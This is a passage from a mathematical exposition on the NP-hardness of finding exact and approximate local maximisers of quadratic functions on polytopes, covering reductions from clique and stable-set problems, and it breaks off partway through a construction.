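The easy test can give the wrong answer at a corner, because it includes directions that leave the box. The graph with four vertices and only the edges ab and cd has ω = 2, so for k = 2.5 the origin is a global maximiser of f_k on the box. But along (t, t, −t, −t) the coordinates sum to zero, so there is no penalty, and f_k = 4t². The function therefore curves upward in a direction that leaves the box, and Q is copositive but not positive semidefinite.

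Copositivity also matters at points other than corners. Bomze's *Copositivity for second-order optimality conditions in general smooth optimization problems* describes a criterion that covers every KKT point of a quadratic function on a polyhedron. Such a point is a local maximiser exactly when the function does not curve upward along any feasible direction in which it is flat to first order. If the function decreases to first order in every feasible direction, the criterion holds automatically. If the flat directions form a linear subspace, as they do at an interior point, the elimination test applies. At the origin, f_k is flat to first order in every direction with no negative entries, so checking the criterion means solving the full copositivity problem.

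### How the first hardness proofs worked

The earliest proofs that testing a given point is hard came well before Cai and colleagues used f_k, and they did not start from cliques. Murty and Kabadi asked how hard it is to decide, given an integer matrix D, whether the origin fails to be a local minimum of xᵀDx over all x with no negative entries. They started from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers d₁, …, dₙ add up exactly to a target d₀.

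Their construction gives each number dⱼ two variables, yⱼ and sⱼ, neither of which may be negative. It begins with the function

(Σdⱼyⱼ − d₀)² + c·Σ(yⱼ + sⱼ − 1)² + Σyⱼsⱼ,

where c is a positive constant. All three parts are zero only if every yⱼ is 0 or 1, with sⱼ = 1 − yⱼ, and the numbers with yⱼ = 1 add up to d₀. Further steps turn this into the question of whether a quadratic form takes a negative value on an enlarged simplex. Scaling then moves the question to the origin, as it does for f_k. Murty and Kabadi concluded that testing whether a matrix fails to be copositive is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

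Panos Pardalos and Georg Schnitger gave a different proof in 1988. According to Liberti, they started from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula whose clauses each offer three alternatives can be true. They constructed a quadratic program in which a certain point is not a local minimum exactly when the formula can be true. Stephen Vavasis gave a third proof, which starts from the clique problem and uses a variant of the Motzkin–Straus program. His proof is the closest of the three to the argument with f_k.

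Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, because one can list all the totals up to d₀ that some subset reaches. A reduction from it therefore shows only that the test is hard for matrices with very large entries, as Liberti notes in the related case of global quadratic optimisation. Reducing from the clique problem avoids this limitation. With k = r − ½, multiplying f_k by 2k gives whole-number coefficients, 2 for adjacent pairs and −(2r − 3) for the rest, so none is larger in size than 2d.

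The clique construction also leaves a wider gap between the two answers. For a general whole-number matrix, Murty and Kabadi show that the best value on the box is either 0 or at least 2^(−L), where L is the length of the input, so the gap can be extremely small. The maximum of f_k on the box is either 0 or more than ½, since setting t = 1 on a largest clique gives ω(ω − k)/k. This wider gap helps prove hardness for algorithms that may make small errors.

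These proofs all concern a point chosen in advance, and a function may have other local maximisers that are easy to recognise. Ahmadi and Zhang give an example which, restated for maximisation on the square [0,1]², is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The origin is not a local maximiser, because f(0, t) = 2t². The corner (1, 0) is a local maximiser, because f is 0 there and equals 2x₂(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 0 at every nearby feasible point. An algorithm can return (1, 0) without testing the origin, so the hardness of testing a given point leaves open whether some local maximiser is always easy to find.

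## Can an exact local maximiser be found in polynomial time?

In 1992 Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis listed seven open problems about the complexity of numerical optimisation. One was how hard it is to find any local minimiser of a non-convex quadratic function on a polytope. Researchers already knew that testing whether a given point is a local minimiser is NP-hard, but perhaps, in the words that Ahmadi and Zhang quote, "another point can be found that is easily verified as a local minimizer".

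Zhang (2020) adds in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* that a fast test of whether a given point is a local maximiser would not solve the search problem either, because we would still not know which points to test.

The function 2x₂² − 2x₁x₂ from the end of the previous section equals −xᵀQx, where Q is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, −2). Q is not copositive, yet the function has a local maximiser at (1, 0) among the points with no negative coordinates. So −xᵀQx has a local maximiser over these points whenever Q is copositive, but the converse is false. We therefore need a further idea to show that finding a local maximiser is hard using the hardness of testing copositivity.

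Ahmadi and Zhang used a family of matrices for which the converse holds, so a matrix in the family is copositive if its function has a local maximiser among the points with no negative coordinates. This let them prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a local maximiser of every quadratic function on a polytope. This is true even if the algorithm only has to find a point within distance c^d of a local maximiser, where d is the number of variables and c is any constant.

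### The reduction from Stable Set

Take a graph with d vertices and adjacency matrix A, and suppose we want to know whether it has a stable set of r vertices. Let α be the size of its largest stable set, and let k = r − ½. The reduction produces the function

h(x) = (Σxᵢ)² − k(Σxᵢ² + xᵀAx)

on the polytope given by x ≥ 0 and Σxᵢ ≤ R, where R = ⌈3c^d√d⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This polytope is a pyramid with its tip at the origin. We will call the set of points with Σxᵢ = R the far face.

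The function h is k times the function f_k of the complement graph, so it inherits two properties from the previous section. It scales as h(tx) = t²h(x), and

h(x) ≤ (Σxᵢ)²(1 − k/α),

with equality when the weight is spread equally over a largest stable set. If the graph has no stable set of r vertices, then α < k and h is negative everywhere except at the origin. If it has one, then α > k and h is positive along some ray from the origin.

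Ahmadi and Zhang's proof rests on two claims:

- If α < k, the origin is the only local maximiser.
- If α > k, every local maximiser lies on the far face.

The smallest example has two vertices, with r = 2 and k = 1.5. Setting c = 1 gives R = ⌈3√2⌉ = 5.

| | The vertices are adjacent | The vertices are not adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stable set | 1 vertex | 2 vertices |
| h(x₁, x₂) | −½(x₁ + x₂)² | 2x₁x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) |
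| Only local maximiser | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Value there | 0 | 6.25 |

### Why no other point can be a local maximiser

The first claim follows from the scaling property. If α < k, h is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the origin is the global maximiser. At any other feasible point x, shrinking x slightly towards the origin multiplies h(x) by a factor just below 1. This raises h because h(x) is negative, so x is not a local maximiser.

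To prove the second claim, suppose that α > k. The origin is not a local maximiser, because h is positive arbitrarily close to it. Suppose, for contradiction, that some other point x with Σxᵢ < R is a local maximiser. Let S be the set of vertices with positive weight at x, and let M be the submatrix of kA + kI − J with rows and columns indexed by S. When the other coordinates are zero, h equals −yᵀMy, where y lists the coordinates in S. Each of these coordinates can move a little in both directions without leaving the polytope, so the restriction of x to S is an unconstrained local maximiser of −yᵀMy, which gives two conditions.

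The gradient vanishes by the first-order condition, so My = 0 and h(x) = 0. If the largest stable set inside S had fewer than k vertices, h(x) would be negative. So S contains a stable set of at least k vertices.

The second-order condition is that −yᵀMy does not curve upward in any direction, which means M is positive semidefinite. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, and by the criterion in the previous section, M is copositive only if no stable set inside S has more than k vertices.

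The two conditions together require the largest stable set in S to have exactly k vertices. But k = r − ½ is not a whole number, so no such x exists.

Pardalos and Vavasis had in mind that an algorithm might avoid a hard point by finding an easier local maximiser, and the construction prevents this when α < k. It is easy to confirm that a non-zero point below the far face is not a local maximiser. If h(x) is not zero, scaling x up or down raises h. If h(x) is zero, either the gradient on S is non-zero or h curves upward in some direction on S, and linear algebra finds an uphill direction in both cases. The origin is the only point below the far face that is hard to judge.

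Ahmadi and Zhang derive the two conditions slightly differently. They replace each xᵢ by zᵢ², which removes the constraint x ≥ 0 and turns h into a polynomial of degree four. They then apply the standard gradient and curvature conditions to that polynomial and translate the result back to the quadratic. Along the way, they prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree four has a local maximiser. For degree three, their companion paper, *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020), shows how to decide this by solving semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation problem.

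### What goes wrong when k is a whole number

Consider a graph with two vertices on the left and three on the right, where each left vertex is adjacent to each right vertex. Its largest stable set is the right side, so α = 3. Suppose that we use k = 2 to test whether α is greater than 2. Write a and b for the weights on the left, and Y for the total weight on the right. Then h is at most

−(a − b)² − 2(a + b)Y + Y².

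At a = b = t and Y = 0, h is 0. Nearby, Y is much smaller than a + b, so h is at most 0. Each of these points is therefore a local maximiser, although none of them lies on the far face when 2t < R and the graph has a stable set of more than k vertices. An algorithm could return one of them, arbitrarily close to the origin, and we would learn nothing about α.

With k = 2.5 the same points have h = −t², so moving towards the origin raises h and the false solutions disappear. Putting weight t on each vertex of the right side gives h = 1.5t², which increases with t until the point reaches the far face.

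### From a local maximiser to a stable set

We can quickly turn an exact local maximiser x on the far face into a stable set of r vertices, rather than only learning whether one exists. We must have h(x) ≥ 0, since otherwise shrinking x would raise h. If two adjacent vertices both have positive weight, h changes linearly as we shift weight between them, as in the proof of the Motzkin–Straus theorem. We can therefore move all the weight of one vertex to the other, in whichever direction does not lower h.

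After fewer than d such moves, the remaining weight lies on a stable set. If this set has m vertices, h is at most R²(1 − k/m). Since h is still at least 0, m is at least k, and therefore at least r. So in these instances, finding a local maximiser on the far face is enough to find such a stable set.

### How large an error can the algorithm make?

Suppose an algorithm returns a point p within distance c^d of some local maximiser. If the graph has no stable set of r vertices, the local maximiser is the origin, so p has length at most c^d. If it has such a set, the local maximiser is on the far face. The nearest point of that face to the origin has all coordinates equal to R/d, so its distance from the origin is R/√d ≥ 3c^d, and p has length at least 2c^d. Computing the length of p therefore decides Stable Set. The same argument covers algorithms that find exact local maximisers, since their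 error is zero.

The allowed error of c^d is large, but so is the polytope. With c = 10 and d = 100, the error is 10^100 and R = 3 × 10^101, which makes the error about 2.4 per cent of the polytope's diameter. The input remains short because R has only 102 digits, and in general the number of digits grows in proportion to d.

Dividing all coordinates by R turns the polytope into the set x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1, changes h only by a constant factor, and shrinks the allowed error to about 1/(3√d), or 0.033 for d = 100. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about moderate relative error on a polytope of fixed size. Ahmadi and Hall make the same point about critical points. Replacing f(x) by f(x/s) stretches all distances by s, so rescaling can make any hardness result for an absolute distance look stronger without adding information.

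Ahmadi and Zhang give two versions of the theorem that do not need huge numbers. In one, they set R = ⌈3d^(c+0.5)⌉ and show that it is hard to come within distance d^c of a local maximiser. This version also covers pseudo-polynomial algorithms, whose running time may grow with the size of the numbers in the input rather than their number of digits. The original theorem does not cover them because its R is exponentially large, so such an algorithm could take exponential time.

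In the other version, R = 2d and all the numbers in the input are integers of size at most 2d. The far face is then at distance 2√d from the origin, so for any constant η < 1, no point is within η√d of both. After rescaling to Σxᵢ ≤ 1, an error of η/(2√d) is therefore hard to achieve for every constant η < 1.

These results leave a wide range of errors undecided. On the rescaled polytope, every feasible point is within distance 1 of the origin, so returning the origin achieves an error of 1, but the proof covers errors only up to 1/(2√d). For critical points of functions on the whole space, Ahmadi and Hall came much closer to the trivial bound. If a function of n variables has a critical point whose coordinates are all −r, 0 or r, the origin is within distance r√n of it. They proved that reducing this distance to r·n^(0.5−η) is NP-hard for any fixed η > 0.

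The proof puts many copies of one clique problem into a single function, each with its own variables. An algorithm's total error is divided among the copies, so at least one copy has error less than r. The signs of the coordinates in that copy then show which vertices form the clique.

### Does a local maximiser exist, and is it unique?

A smooth function always has a local maximiser on a polytope, and if the function is quadratic, at least one has rational coordinates short enough to write down in polynomial time. A function may have none on an unbounded polyhedron. If we remove the constraint Σxᵢ ≤ R from the reduction, there is no far face, so the origin is the only local maximiser if α < k and there is none if α > k. Ahmadi and Zhang conclude that it is NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic function has a local maximiser on a polyhedron.

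The decision problem is probably not in NP either. In the reduction, a local maximiser exists exactly when the graph has no stable set of r vertices. If there were always a short proof that a local maximiser exists, there would always be a short proof that a graph has no such stable set, and NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

Pardalos and Vavasis also asked whether the search becomes easier when there is only one local maximiser, which must then be the global one. Ahmadi and Zhang proved the related result that P = NP if a polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether a quadratic function on a polytope has a unique local maximiser, and return it if so. On the function h, such an algorithm returns the origin if α < k. If α > k, it either returns a point on the far face or reports that there are several local maximisers. There are several, for example, when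 the graph is a cycle of four vertices and r = 2, because this graph has two largest stable sets.

The original question is about a weaker algorithm, which only has to work when the local maximiser is unique. On the four-vertex cycle it could return anything, including the origin, and we could not tell that answer from the one for a graph with no stable set of two vertices. Ahmadi and Zhang's theorem therefore leaves the original question open. Ahmadi and Hall give some evidence of hardness for a related problem, in which the function is bounded below on the whole space and its only critical points are its global minimisers. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds a critical point of every such function would refute the Planted Clique conjecture, according to which no fast algorithm can find a moderately large clique hidden in a random graph.

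*Finite convergence of sum-of-squares hierarchies for the stability number of a graph* (2021) shows that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic function on the simplex has finitely many global minimisers. The proof uses the function xᵀ(A + I)x, where A is the adjacency matrix of a graph. Its minimum on the simplex is 1/α, where α is the size of the graph's largest stable set. An edge is critical if removing it increases α by one. If the edge between i and j is critical, removing it creates a stable set of α + 1 vertices that includes both. Giving weight 1/α to each of the other α − 1 vertices and splitting the remaining 1/α between i and j in any proportion always attains the minimum, so a single critical edge gives infinitely many minimisers.

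Vargas (2024), in *On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies*, uses the same fact to study the Lasserre hierarchy, a standard method for global optimisation that solves increasingly large convex problems whose optimal values approach the true minimum. Vargas doubles the coefficient of every edge except one and considers graphs where no two adjacent vertices have the same other neighbours. The paper shows that the hierarchy then reaches the exact minimum after finitely many steps only if the remaining edge is not critical. Recognising critical edges is NP-hard, so deciding whether the hierarchy reaches the minimum in finitely many steps is also NP-hard.

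### KKT points

Pardalos and Vavasis also asked about KKT points. Ahmadi and Zhang's reduction does not help with that question, because h has zero gradient at the origin, which is therefore a KKT point for every graph.

Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) settled the question in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* by proving that finding an exact KKT point of a quadratic function on the box [0,1]^d is complete for CLS. CLS is a class of search problems in which two separate arguments guarantee a solution, one about fixed points of a continuous map and one about improving steps that must eventually run out. Completeness means that the problem is in CLS and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

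CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, but finding KKT points is unlikely to be NP-hard, because they always exist and are easy to check. If a problem with those properties were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP. This argument does not apply to finding local maximisers, because nobody knows how to check them quickly in general.

Fearnley and colleagues' 2023 reduction relied on quadratic functions whose coefficients could differ in size by an exponentially large factor. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, removed this requirement by replacing a tiny coefficient such as 2^(−50) with a chain of 52 extra variables linked by small whole-number coefficients. A signal halves repeatedly as it passes along the chain, so the extreme precision moves from the coefficients into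 the values of the variables.

This result depends on the squared terms. If every term is linear in each variable and the coefficients are small integers, an algorithm can start at a corner of the box and switch one coordinate at a time between 0 and 1 whenever this improves the function. Each switch improves it by at least 1, so the process soon ends at a KKT point.

### Where local is easier than global

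Ahmadi and Zhang hoped that their result would encourage a search for classes of quadratic functions whose local optima are easier to find than their global ones. One class was already known when Pardalos and Vavasis wrote their list. In a knapsack problem, the function is a sum of single-variable terms, and the constraints are bounds on each variable plus one linear constraint on all of them. Jorge Moré and Vavasis showed in 1990 that when the goal is to minimise a sum of concave terms, an algorithm can find a local minimum in polynomial time, although finding a global one is NP-hard. *Local minima for indefinite quadratic knapsack problems* extends the algorithm to quadratic functions that mix convex and concave terms, with a running time of order d(log d)².

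The polytope in Ahmadi and Zhang's reduction is as simple as the one in a knapsack problem, with only the bounds x ≥ 0 and the single constraint Σxᵢ ≤ R. Unlike a knapsack objective, h contains products xᵢxⱼ, which are needed to encode which vertices are adjacent.

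## Does allowing a small error make the problem tractable?

Ahmadi and Zhang's theorem covers algorithms that return a point close to an exact local maximiser. An algorithm could instead look for a point that no short move improves by more than ε, even if that point is far from every exact local maximiser. Gradient ascent finds such points when ε is slightly above Lδ²/2, which raises the question of whether a better method could work for much smaller ε.

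Cai and colleagues proved that this hope fails if ε is small enough. For every δ up to 1, finding an (ε, δ)-local maximiser is NP-hard when ε ≤ δ²/(16d²), where d is the number of variables. The theorem appears in the extended version of their paper. The version Cai and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 concentrates on efficient algorithms. Their hard functions are the ones that encode the clique number ω of a graph with adjacency matrix A,

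f_k(x) = xᵀAx − (1 − 1/k)(Σxᵢ)².

When k < ω, f_k rises along some direction from the origin, and when k > ω it falls along every direction. If the rise were slight enough, an algorithm with a small tolerance could return the origin in both cases. The proof therefore has to show that the rise is large compared with ε and that no point close to the origin is an acceptable answer when k < ω.

### Bounds on the hard functions

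Hardness would mean little if f_k were extremely steep or sharply curved, because algorithms may take time polynomial in G and L. We can bound both constants. Let s be the sum of the coordinates of x. The i-th entry of the gradient is 2(Ax)ᵢ − 2(1 − 1/k)s. Since (Ax)ᵢ lies between 0 and s, each entry is at most 2s in absolute value, so the gradient has length at most 2√d·s. The second derivatives are 2/k for adjacent pairs of vertices and −2(1 − 1/k) for all other pairs. All are at most 2 in absolute value, so f_k is 2d-smooth. Since xᵀAx lies between 0 and s², f_k(x) lies between −s² and s².

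The maximum size of s depends on the polytope. Cai and colleagues first used the box and later switched to the smaller polytope x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1.

| | Box [0,1]^d | x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest size s | d | 1 |
| Values of f_k | between −d² and d² | between −1 and 1 |
| Lipschitz constant G | of order d^(3/2) | of order √d |
| Smoothness L | 2d | 2d |

All these quantities are polynomial in d on both polytopes. The proof below works on both because it only uses moves that shrink a point or end at a point of size at most 1.

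### The key lemma

Let 0 < δ ≤ 1, and let k be a whole number between 1 and d.

- If k ≥ ω + 1, no point of size δ/2 or more is a (δ²/(8d²), δ)-local maximiser of f_k.
- If k < ω, no point of size δ/2 or less is a (δ²/(8d²), δ)-local maximiser of f_k.

The proof uses two properties of f_k that we already have. Scaling x by t multiplies f_k(x) by t², and f_k(x) ≤ s²(1/k − 1/ω), with equality when the weight is spread equally over a largest clique. The proof also uses the fact that the reciprocals of any two different whole numbers between 1 and d differ by more than 1/d², so 1/k and 1/ω do too when k ≠ ω.

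Suppose first that k ≥ ω + 1, and let x have size s ≥ δ/2. Then f_k(x) is negative, and in fact below −s²/d². We move x towards the origin by the fraction a = δ/(2s), which is at most 1. The length of a vector with no negative entries is at most its size, so this move has length at most as = δ/2. It multiplies the value by (1 − a)², so f_k rises by (2a − a²)|f_k(x)|, which is at least a|f_k(x)|. This is more than

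(δ/(2s)) · (s²/d²) = δs/(2d²) ≥ δ²/(4d²),

or twice what the lemma requires.

Suppose that k < ω, and let x have size s ≤ δ/2. Let x* be the point that gives each vertex of a largest clique the weight 1/ω, so that f_k(x*) = 1/k − 1/ω > 1/d². A jump from x to (δ/2)x* is available, because both points have length at most δ/2 and the jump therefore has length at most δ. By the scaling property, the value at (δ/2)x* is more than δ²/(4d²). If f_k(x) ≤ δ²/(8d²), the jump therefore gains more than δ²/(8d²).

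If f_k(x) is larger than that, we double x instead, because the jump may fail. For example, if x is already (δ/2)x*, the jump leaves x unchanged. Doubling moves x by at most δ/2, and the new point has size at most δ ≤ 1, so it is feasible. The value quadruples, so the gain is 3f_k(x), which is more than 3δ²/(8d²). This completes the proof.

Cai and colleagues choose between the two moves with a slightly different test, comparing f_k(x)/s² with 1/(2d²), and they lengthen x by a fixed amount instead of doubling it. They get the same bound.

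The lemma lets us learn about the graph from the size of a single point. If an algorithm returns a (δ²/(8d²), δ)-local maximiser, then k ≤ ω if its size is above δ/2, and k ≥ ω if its size is below δ/2. We don't need to check that the point is an approximate local maximiser.

The lemma locates approximate solutions less precisely than Ahmadi and Zhang's argument locates exact ones, but its proof is shorter. In their reduction, every local maximiser lies on the far face of the polytope if the graph has a large enough stable set. Under the lemma, a solution for k < ω may lie anywhere outside a small region around the origin. An exact local maximiser only has to be maximal in some neighbourhood, which can be arbitrarily small, so Ahmadi and Zhang had to exclude false solutions using conditions on the gradient and the curvature. An (ε, δ)-local maximiser must be approximately maximal among all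 points within distance δ, so a direct jump towards the clique is enough to exclude a false one.

### What happens when k equals the clique number

The lemma does not cover the case k = ω, where the origin is one of many global maximisers. For example, when the graph is a triangle and k = 3, every point (t, t, t) is a global maximiser. An algorithm may return any of these points, so we can infer nothing from the size of its answer.

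Cai and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They run the hypothetical algorithm on f_1, f_2, …, f_d and take the smallest k for which the returned point has size at most δ/2. (If there is none, ω = d.) Every k below ω gives a point larger than δ/2, and k = ω + 1 gives a smaller one, so the result is either ω or ω + 1. A theorem that only shows it is hard to compute ω exactly therefore does not immediately apply.

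They therefore rely on a theorem about approximating the clique number ω, the size of a graph's largest clique. Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, proved that for every η > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate ω within a factor of d^(1−η) on graphs with d vertices. Guessing ω = 1 is always correct to within a factor of d, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better than this guess on every graph. With a million vertices and η = 0.1, the factor d^(1−η) is about 250,000. By contrast, confusing ω with ω + 1 is an error of at most a factor of two.

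Johan Håstad had obtained the same factor in 1999 with a randomised reduction, which shows only that a fast approximation algorithm would give fast randomised algorithms for NP. Zuckerman replaced the random choices with a deterministic construction based on dispersers, combinatorial objects related to methods for extracting nearly perfect random bits from imperfect sources. With this change, a fast approximation algorithm would imply P = NP.

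Zuckerman's theorem is much stronger than necessary for an ambiguity of one. Suppose we take two copies of the graph and join every vertex of one copy to every vertex of the other. A largest clique in the new graph consists of a largest clique from each copy, so the clique number doubles to 2ω. The procedure then returns 2ω or 2ω + 1, and halving this and rounding down gives ω. The theorem is mainly useful when the possible clique numbers are far apart, because 1/k and 1/ω are then far apart too, which leaves room for a larger ε.

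### Using a k that is not a whole number

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose k = r − ½ for a whole number r between 2 and d, as in Ahmadi and Zhang's reduction, so that k never equals ω. Then 1/k and 1/ω are closer together than before, but they still differ by more than 1/(2d²). Repeating the proof with this smaller gap halves every bound, so the lemma holds with δ²/(16d²) in place of δ²/(8d²). The returned point has size above δ/2 if the graph has a clique of r vertices and below δ/2 if it doesn't. One run of the algorithm therefore decides whether such a clique exists, and the proof needs only the ordinary NP-hardness of the clique problem.

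This version also lets us recover a clique. Suppose ε ≤ δ²/(16d²) and the algorithm returns an (ε, δ)-local maximiser x of size s ≥ δ/2. If f_k(x) is negative, shrinking x by the fraction δ/(2s) increases f_k by at least δ|f_k(x)|/(2s). This increase is at most ε, so f_k(x)/s² is at least −1/(4d²) whether or not f_k(x) is negative.

Next, we shift weight between non-adjacent vertices, as in the proof of the Motzkin–Straus theorem, until it all lies on a clique of m vertices. The shifts keep s fixed and do not lower f_k, and f_k/s² is then at most 1/k − 1/m. If m were less than r, this would be below −1/(2d²), which contradicts the earlier bound, so the clique has at least r vertices.

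The shifts may take a coordinate above 1, outside the box, but the bounds on f_k still hold there because they apply to every x with no negative entries. A returned point of size δ/2 or more therefore either leads to a clique of r vertices, which anyone can check, or proves that the algorithm made a mistake.

### The theorem

Cai and colleagues state the hardness result in two parts. Both concern quadratic functions with G of order √d and L = 2d on the polytope x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1.

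1. Let 0 < δ ≤ 1 and ε ≤ δ²/(16d²). If an algorithm finds an (ε, δ)-local maximiser in time polynomial in d, then P = NP.
2. Let g be any polynomial in G, L and d, and let c be any positive constant. If an algorithm finds an (ε, δ)-local maximiser with ε = g·δ^(2+c), for every δ between 0 and (1/(16d²g))^(1/c), in time polynomial in d, then P = NP.

For part 1, the key lemma would allow ε up to δ²/(8d²). The extra factor of two arises because Cai and colleagues first prove a version of the theorem about probability distributions over points, and that version loses half of the gain.

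The errors in part 1 are small but not extremely small. With 100 variables and δ = 0.1, the bound δ²/(16d²) is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, well within the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. If 1/δ is at most polynomial in d, so is 1/ε, and the theorem also rules out running times polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Part 2 covers an error of ε = g·δ^(2+c), where g is a polynomial in d that can be huge and the power 2 + c can be only slightly above 2. It follows from part 1 if we choose δ = (1/(16d²g))^(1/c). Then g·δ^c = 1/(16d²), so ε = δ²/(16d²), and part 1 applies. For example, d = 10, g = 1 and c = 1 give δ = 1/1,600, and the error δ³ equals δ²/1,600.

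A smaller c requires a smaller δ. With c = 0.1 in the same example, δ is about 10⁻³². For any constant c, 1/δ is still polynomial in d. But if c shrank towards zero as d grew, δ might have to be exponentially small. An algorithm whose running time grows with 1/δ could then take exponential time without contradicting the theorem.

Cai and colleagues' theorem and Ahmadi and Zhang's theorem on exact local maximisers do not directly imply each other, although Cai and colleagues describe theirs as a generalisation. Even for a quadratic function, an exact local maximiser can fail the approximate test. For example, 0 is an exact local maximiser of f(x) = x² − 0.1x on [0,1], but f(0.5) = 0.2, so 0 fails with δ = 0.5 for any ε below 0.2. A fast algorithm for exact local maximisers could return points that fail the approximate test, and a fast algorithm for approximate ones could return points that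 are not exact local maximisers, so each kind of algorithm has to be ruled out by its own proof.

### The triangle and the path at δ = ½

The triangle on the vertices a, b and c and the path with edges ab and bc illustrate the size of the gains. As before, let k = 2.5, so that f(x) = xᵀAx − 0.6(a + b + c)². With d = 3 and δ = ½, the dividing size δ/2 is ¼. The bound δ²/(8d²) is about 0.0035, and the bound δ²/(16d²), which the proof guarantees for this k, is about 0.0017.

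The triangle has ω = 3, so every point of size up to ¼ should have an improving move. The path has ω = 2, so every point of size ¼ or more should have one. The table shows the moves from the proof applied to several starting points.

| Graph | Start | Value | Move | New value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | jump to (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Triangle | (1/4, 0, 0) | −0.0375 | jump to (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0.0042 | 0.0417 |
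| Triangle | (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0.0042 | double to (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.0167 | 0.0125 |
| Path | (1/16, 1/8, 1/16) | −0.0063 | shrink to (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.0063 |
| Path | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | −0.1 | shrink to (3/16, 3/8, 3/16) | −0.0563 | 0.0438 |

Every gain in the table exceeds both bounds, and better moves exist than the ones in the proof. From the origin, the best move of length ½ on the triangle's function goes to about (0.29, 0.29, 0.29) and gains 0.05, twelve times the gain from the jump. A direct calculation shows that the best gain is at least 0.05 at every point of size up to ¼ on the box.

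For the path, the origin is the global maximiser, so the best possible move from (1/16, 1/8, 1/16) is to the origin. This move gains 0.00625, and moving to the origin from any other point of size ¼ or more gains at least as much. Any ε below 0.00625 is therefore small enough for us to tell the two graphs apart by the size of the returned point. This threshold is nearly twice δ²/(8d²), so the constants in the lemma are conservative, but here by less than a factor of two.

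### Why earlier hardness results did not settle the question

The earlier hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues applies only when δ is as large as the diameter of the box, which makes any approximate local maximiser an approximate global one.

One version of the argument, restated here for maximisation, starts from a logical formula with d variables and constructs a function on [0,1]^d. Each corner of the cube represents a truth assignment, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The function equals 1 at corners whose assignments satisfy the formula and 0 at all other corners. Between corners it interpolates smoothly, and its value at any point depends on at most d + 1 corners.

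If the formula has a satisfying assignment and δ = √d, the function is positive at every (ε, δ)-local maximiser with ε < 1. At most d + 1 corners determine its value there, and at least one of them satisfies the formula, so we can find a satisfying assignment by checking each corner. Since the function only takes values between 0 and 1, this reduction tolerates a much larger error than the clique reduction does.

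The argument fails when δ is small. If the function's values near a point depend only on corners that do not satisfy the formula, the function is zero throughout that neighbourhood. The point is then an (ε, δ)-local maximiser for every ε ≥ 0, and an algorithm may return it. We would then learn nothing about whether any corner elsewhere in the box satisfies the formula.

Shrinking the box to diameter δ does not fix the argument, because it only changes the units, and every point's neighbourhood is still the whole box.

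In the clique reduction, by contrast, the polytope and L = 2d stay fixed while δ can be any number up to 1. On a box with 100 variables, whose diameter is 10, the theorem applies to both δ = 1 and δ = 0.001. The theorem holds for all these δ because f_k has the same shape at every scale around the origin, so the clique number affects its values within any distance δ.

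## At what error does the problem become hard?

Gradient ascent works for every ε above Lδ²/2, and the clique reduction proves hardness for every ε up to δ²/(16d²). The functions in the reduction have L = 2d, which makes the gradient ascent threshold dδ², or 16d³ times the largest error the reduction covers. With 100 variables, that factor is 16 million, so the reduction does not rule out a fast algorithm that is a thousand times more accurate than gradient ascent.

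One published result narrows the gap, but only when δ is as large as the whole box. Cai and colleagues derive it from the work of Daskalakis and colleagues, and it covers ε up to 1/24 for functions with L = d and δ = √d. In this case Lδ²/2 is d²/2, so a gap of a factor of 12d² remains. No published theorem seems to narrow the gap for small δ.

The gap can still be closed, because finding an (ε, δ)-local maximiser over a polytope is NP-hard for every ε below Lδ²/2 by a fixed percentage, however small. The constructions below combine published hardness theorems with calculations that seem to be unpublished, so the proofs appear in full.

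### How much curvature a reduction uses

Take a quadratic function with f(tx) = t²f(x), on a polytope with a corner at the origin. Suppose that lengthening a feasible point keeps it feasible as long as its length stays at most 1, as on the box. Suppose also that, for some number μ > 0, one of these statements is true:

- f(x) ≤ −μ‖x‖² for every feasible x.
- f(u) ≥ μ for some feasible u of length 1.

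We can tell these situations apart using the moves from the proof for f_k. If f(x) ≤ −μ‖x‖² everywhere, shrinking any point of length at least δ/2 gains at least μδ²/4. If there is a u with f(u) ≥ μ, jumping to (δ/2)u or doubling gains at least 3μδ²/16 from any point of length at most δ/2. So for δ ≤ 1 and ε below 3μδ²/16, the returned point is shorter than δ/2 in the first case and longer than δ/2 in the second.

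Since |f(x)| is at most L‖x‖²/2, μ cannot exceed L/2. A good reduction makes μ a large fraction of L/2. For f_k, μ is about 1/d² and L/2 is d, so the fraction is only about 1/d³.

### A wider gap between clique numbers

The reduction with f_k has to separate clique numbers that may differ by only one. Zuckerman's theorem allows much more. For every τ > 0, it is NP-hard to tell graphs with ω ≥ d^(1−τ) from graphs with ω ≤ d^τ. To use this, we set k = d^τ and λ = d^(1−2τ)/2 and take

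f(x) = f_k(x) − λ‖x‖²

on the box [0,1]^d.

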